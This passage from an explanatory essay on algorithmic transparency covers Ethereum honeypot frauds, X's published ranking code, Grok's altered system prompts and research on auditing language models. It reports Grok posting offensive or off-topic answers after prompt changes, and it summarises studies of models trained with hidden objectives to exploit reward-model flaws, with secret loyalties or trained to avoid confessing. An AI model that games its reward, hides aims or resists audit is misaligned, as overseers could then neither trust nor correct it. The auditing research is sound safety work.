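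Publishing the source code seems to have been part of the trap. Source code was available for 70% of the flagged programs but for at most a third of all distinct programs, since Etherscan held it for about 50,000 contracts at the time. Victims had to read the code to find the apparent flaw, and many were probably trying to exploit what they took for someone else's mistake. They understood the code well enough to find the false flaw but not the real trap. Most of the flagged contracts also exploited limits in what Etherscan displayed, so even a careful reader of the website could miss something recorded on the ledger.

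Other users exposed some of the frauds. Of the 282 confirmed contracts, 87 had comments on Etherscan, most of them warnings. Sixteen of those contracts had already caught someone when the comment appeared, and only four caught someone afterwards. The creators of another 21 withdrew their bait after a comment. Warnings seem to have helped, but they often came too late, because half of the successful contracts caught someone within 16 hours.

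There is little sign that readable code deterred the creators of these fraudulent contracts, 53 of whom set up at least two. Ethereum identifies users by account number, not name, so a creator risked little more than losing the bait. Even after someone exposed a fraudulent contract, nobody could repair it.

Software analysed the contracts' code much more reliably than the victims had. It took an average of 142 seconds per contract, and 87% of the flagged contracts that the researchers could check were fraudulent. In *A Data Science Approach for Detecting Honeypots in Ethereum* (2020), Camino, Torres and colleagues looked mainly at how money moved in and out of contracts. They found frauds, including two new types, that the earlier software had missed even though the real code was open to everyone.

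### X's recommendation code

On 31 March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code that ranks posts in its "For You" feed. Fortune (2023) reported that readers soon found labels in it such as "author_is_elon", "author_is_democrat" and "author_is_republican". Elon Musk, the company's owner, called the label with his name "weird" and said he had not known about it. The company then removed the labels, according to IFLScience.

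The labels looked suspicious but did not prove misuse. Twitter's engineers said they used them only to collect statistics, and the technologist Anil Dash told Fortune that the truth was probably "pretty boring". Readers had some reason to doubt this, because the newsletter Platformer had reported in February that engineers multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 after he complained about how few people were seeing them. Platformer learned this from people inside the company within days, before Twitter had published any code. Readers could not confirm or refute that report from a label in the code.

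CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, found that the release lacked important settings, the models' weights and the data. A help file gave some values for the ranking formula. If those values were correct, a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered counted for 75.

Readers could misinterpret even the exact numbers in Twitter's code. It multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Arvind Narayanan explained in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this did not mean two to four times as many readers, because a post's spread also depends on how people react to it. Only Twitter could measure the effect. Outsiders would have needed outcome data, and research access to Twitter's data cost about $500,000 a year, according to CSMaP. Some people also misread the code itself, and a false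 rumour spread about how Twitter treated posts on Ukraine.

X published a new version in January 2026. Musk had promised to release all the code that decides which posts and advertisements people see, and to update it every month with notes on the changes, according to PPC Land. The new system works roughly like this:

1. It collects posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform.
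2. A model derived from Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, such as replying, sharing it or blocking its author.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. Posts with higher totals appear more prominently.

heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* notes that X left out the weights in step 3, as well as the model's internal parameters and its training data. Suppose the model gives a political post a 5% chance of a reply and a 1% chance of a block. If a reply earns 10 points and a block costs 20, the post's total is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If a block costs 100 points, the total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the post sinks. The published code would be the same in both cases.

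Readers can find less in the new code than in the old. In 2023 engineers chose and named hundreds of features by hand, so someone searching the code could come across "author_is_elon". X has since removed all of those features. If the new system favours one politician, the preference is probably in the model's parameters or the weights, and X has published neither.

Readers also cannot tell whether the published code is what X runs. The repository's notes describe part of it as "example code", according to a copy of *Phoenix* (2026). *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), an anonymous, AI-assisted analysis, reports that a release in May included a small sample model but not the one X uses, and that the public history of changes had only two entries. If that count is right, readers could not follow the monthly changes that Musk had promised.

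No one has shown from either release that X misused its ranking. According to heise online, X has disclosed more than other social networks, but not enough for anyone to check whether it systematically favours some political content. The EU had fined X €120 million for poor transparency the month before, which suggests a motive other than openness.

### What open weights allow

Some companies publish the weights of their language models, the systems behind chatbots. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, ask it as many questions as they like and retrain it. Testers who run their own copy know which model they are testing, and the company can't see their questions or change the answers. This rules out the kind of cheating Meta allegedly used against Japan's regulators.

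The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, so others could run it outside the company's app. In January 2025, journalists at Wired studied censorship in R1 by comparing the app with copies of the model running elsewhere. Some refusals disappeared outside the app, but other political bias remained, so it had to come from the model itself. Without the weights, testers could not have separated the app's censorship from the model's bias so easily.

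Open weights don't make a model's decision procedure readable, and the tools for interpreting them can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Its title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and got results suggesting that it recognised emotions. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

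The chatbot on a company's website may also differ from the published model, because the company can add filters, hidden instructions or later training.

### Grok's altered instructions

The readable part of a chatbot's procedure is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the company gives the model before a conversation starts. Anyone who can read can understand it, so it is the closest thing in a language model to a published points table.

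xAI did not stop people from viewing Grok's prompt, and in February 2025 several users posted an instruction they had found in it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the line without permission and that Musk was not involved. He said the system was "working as it should" because users had seen the instruction and the company had immediately removed it. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) gives his account.

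In the next incident, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. VentureBeat reported that xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Whoever made the change had got around the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Users and a *New York Times* reporter noticed the strange answers the same day. xAI then promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

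Because xAI published Grok's prompt, the public could debate the changes the company made to it in July. One change had Grok assume the media were biased, and users accused xAI of pushing it to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). xAI also added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

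xAI blamed other instructions. It said that an update on 7 July had accidentally brought old lines back into use for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of those lines told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company was updating the public copy by hand, and he urged it to make the process automatic.

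| Incident in 2025 | Could users read the instructions? | What exposed the problem | How quickly | What xAI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: criticism of Musk and Trump | Yes, by viewing Grok's prompt | Users who read the instruction | Apparently within days | Removed the line |
| May: "white genocide" | xAI had not published them | Irrelevant answers | The same day | Restored the old prompt and began publishing prompts |
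| July: antisemitic posts | Only some of them | Offensive answers | Within hours | Removed the old lines and published a new prompt |

The February case was the only one of the three in which people found the problem by reading the prompt. The instruction affected a narrow topic, and an ordinary user might never have noticed the missing sources. In the other two cases, the answers were odd enough to reveal the problem on their own. A prompt that slightly favoured one politician might also go unnoticed in the answers, and readers would have a better chance of finding it if the published prompt were complete and current.

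These incidents show little deterrence. Someone altered the prompt in May, three months after users had caught the February change. If xAI's account is right, insiders made both changes against the company's wishes, and its penalties were apparently unknown to them or too weak. Outsiders can't check that account. xAI described the July failure as an accident, and fear of exposure does little to prevent accidents.

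A readable instruction may also have effects that nobody can predict from its text. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company had to run experiments, some of which removed instructions, to identify the lines that had caused the July posts. Those lines sound like requests for a lively style. A vague prompt could give a company the same cover that vague instructions gave participants in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues.

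Other influences don't appear in the prompt. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such methods.

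In July, Willison found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question, though its prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI responded by adding an instruction for Grok to give its own reasoned view, and this time Willison (2025) could link to the change in the public record. Such a record, like the dated copies that Chou and colleagues recommend, shows what an operator changed and when, as long as it matches the prompt in use.

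Of the eight companies covered by the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and xAI had published the system prompts of their leading models as of November 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were among those that had not. Anthropic's disclosure covered its website and mobile apps, but not the service that other companies use to build products on its models, and it left out the descriptions of the tools the model could use. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI must include the system prompt in a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator may see instructions that users cannot.

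xAI again turned to publication after a scandal in July 2026. Users discovered that its programming tool could upload the entire folder in which they ran it. One person reported losing control of passwords, private documents and photographs in this way. xAI disabled the feature, Musk promised to delete the data, and the company published the tool's code, as Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, describes. Users had discovered the uploads by watching what the tool did, before they could read its code. Readers can now check whether the published version still contains the feature, but they can't check from the code whether xAI deleted the files.

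### Searching a model for a hidden aim

A company could hide an aim in a model's weights instead of its prompt. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a test of whether auditors could find such an aim. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents describing flaws in the scoring program that developers use to reward good answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They also trained it to exploit such flaws. The model then behaved in whatever way it expected to score well, even where they had not directly trained it to do so.

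Four teams had three days to look for anything worrying. They did not know what the aim was or how the researchers had trained the model.

| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | The model's weights and training data, as well as its answers | All three found the hidden aim |
| One team | Only the answers to questions it submitted | Did not find it |

The successful teams questioned the model, searched its training data and used tools that pick out concepts inside a network. This is good evidence that skilled auditors can find an aim in a model even though nobody can read the whole model. It is weaker evidence about how much each kind of access helps, because only one team lacked the weights and data, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky.

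The auditors also had advantages they would lack in a real case of covert misuse. They knew the model might contain something strange, and the training data included documents that explained it. An operator hiding misuse could remove such documents before handing over the data, or refuse to hand over anything.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Some had a secret political loyalty, which is close to what a dishonest operator might want. Asking the models directly did not reveal these behaviours. The auditor, itself an AI system, performed best with tools that only questioned the model, though tools for examining its internals sometimes helped. Models trained on example conversations were harder to audit than those trained on documents, and extra training against confessing made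 auditing harder still.

These results qualify the four teams' findings. Access to a model's weights helps little if the auditor can't make good use of them, and success depends partly on how carefully someone has hidden the behaviour. But AI auditors can ask thousands of questions for little money, which could make up for the shortage of human readers that weakens many disclosure schemes.

### Are single neurons readable?

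Auditors could make better use of the weights if they understood a model's parts. A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons, which each combine many inputs into one number and pass it on. For years most researchers thought that a typical neuron in a language model mixed unrelated concepts, and that reading neurons one at a time would be hopeless. They instead trained additional models to separate the concepts, which introduced another possible source of error.

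In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was wrong. He counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and calls each a pole. In the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, by its most generous measure.

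Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. He thinks many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself".

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a compatible result by looking at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in the Llama 3.1 model responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel, but it contributes the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that models spread each fact over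 many neurons, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

The number of neurons an auditor would have to read depends on the model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that one model's prediction error rose by only 2.9% when the researchers kept just the most active 8% or so of the neurons in selected parts of it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply based on 23 open models, found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number, for each word or part of a word. Google's largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

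Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of this kind, or 3.3 million poles. If 2% to 4% of the poles remain unexplained, those 65,000 to 130,000 poles may be more than enough to hide a rule. The other three million are also too many to check by hand, so auditors would depend on software to describe them. Auditors would also need to know how the neurons work together, just as understanding a contract takes more than knowing what each word means.

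Readable neurons would still make published weights much more useful to an auditor who suspects something specific. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), also by Shone and Dunlap, tests this on open models that researchers had given hidden behaviours through extra training. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The method suits a regulator who suspects that a company has tampered with a known open model. It would be harder to use on a model that a company trained from scratch, because there might be no clean version to compare it with.

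Proxy features would also remain a problem. If a hiring model penalised women's colleges, an auditor might find a neuron clearly labelled "name of a college" and see nothing wrong. Outsiders can inspect neurons only if they have the weights. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, thinks at least some of Goodfire's methods would probably work on the leading companies' private models, but notes that nobody outside those companies knows.

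Auditors who have a model's weights can already check some of its developers' claims. Developers sometimes say they have made a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap examined public models treated this way and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.
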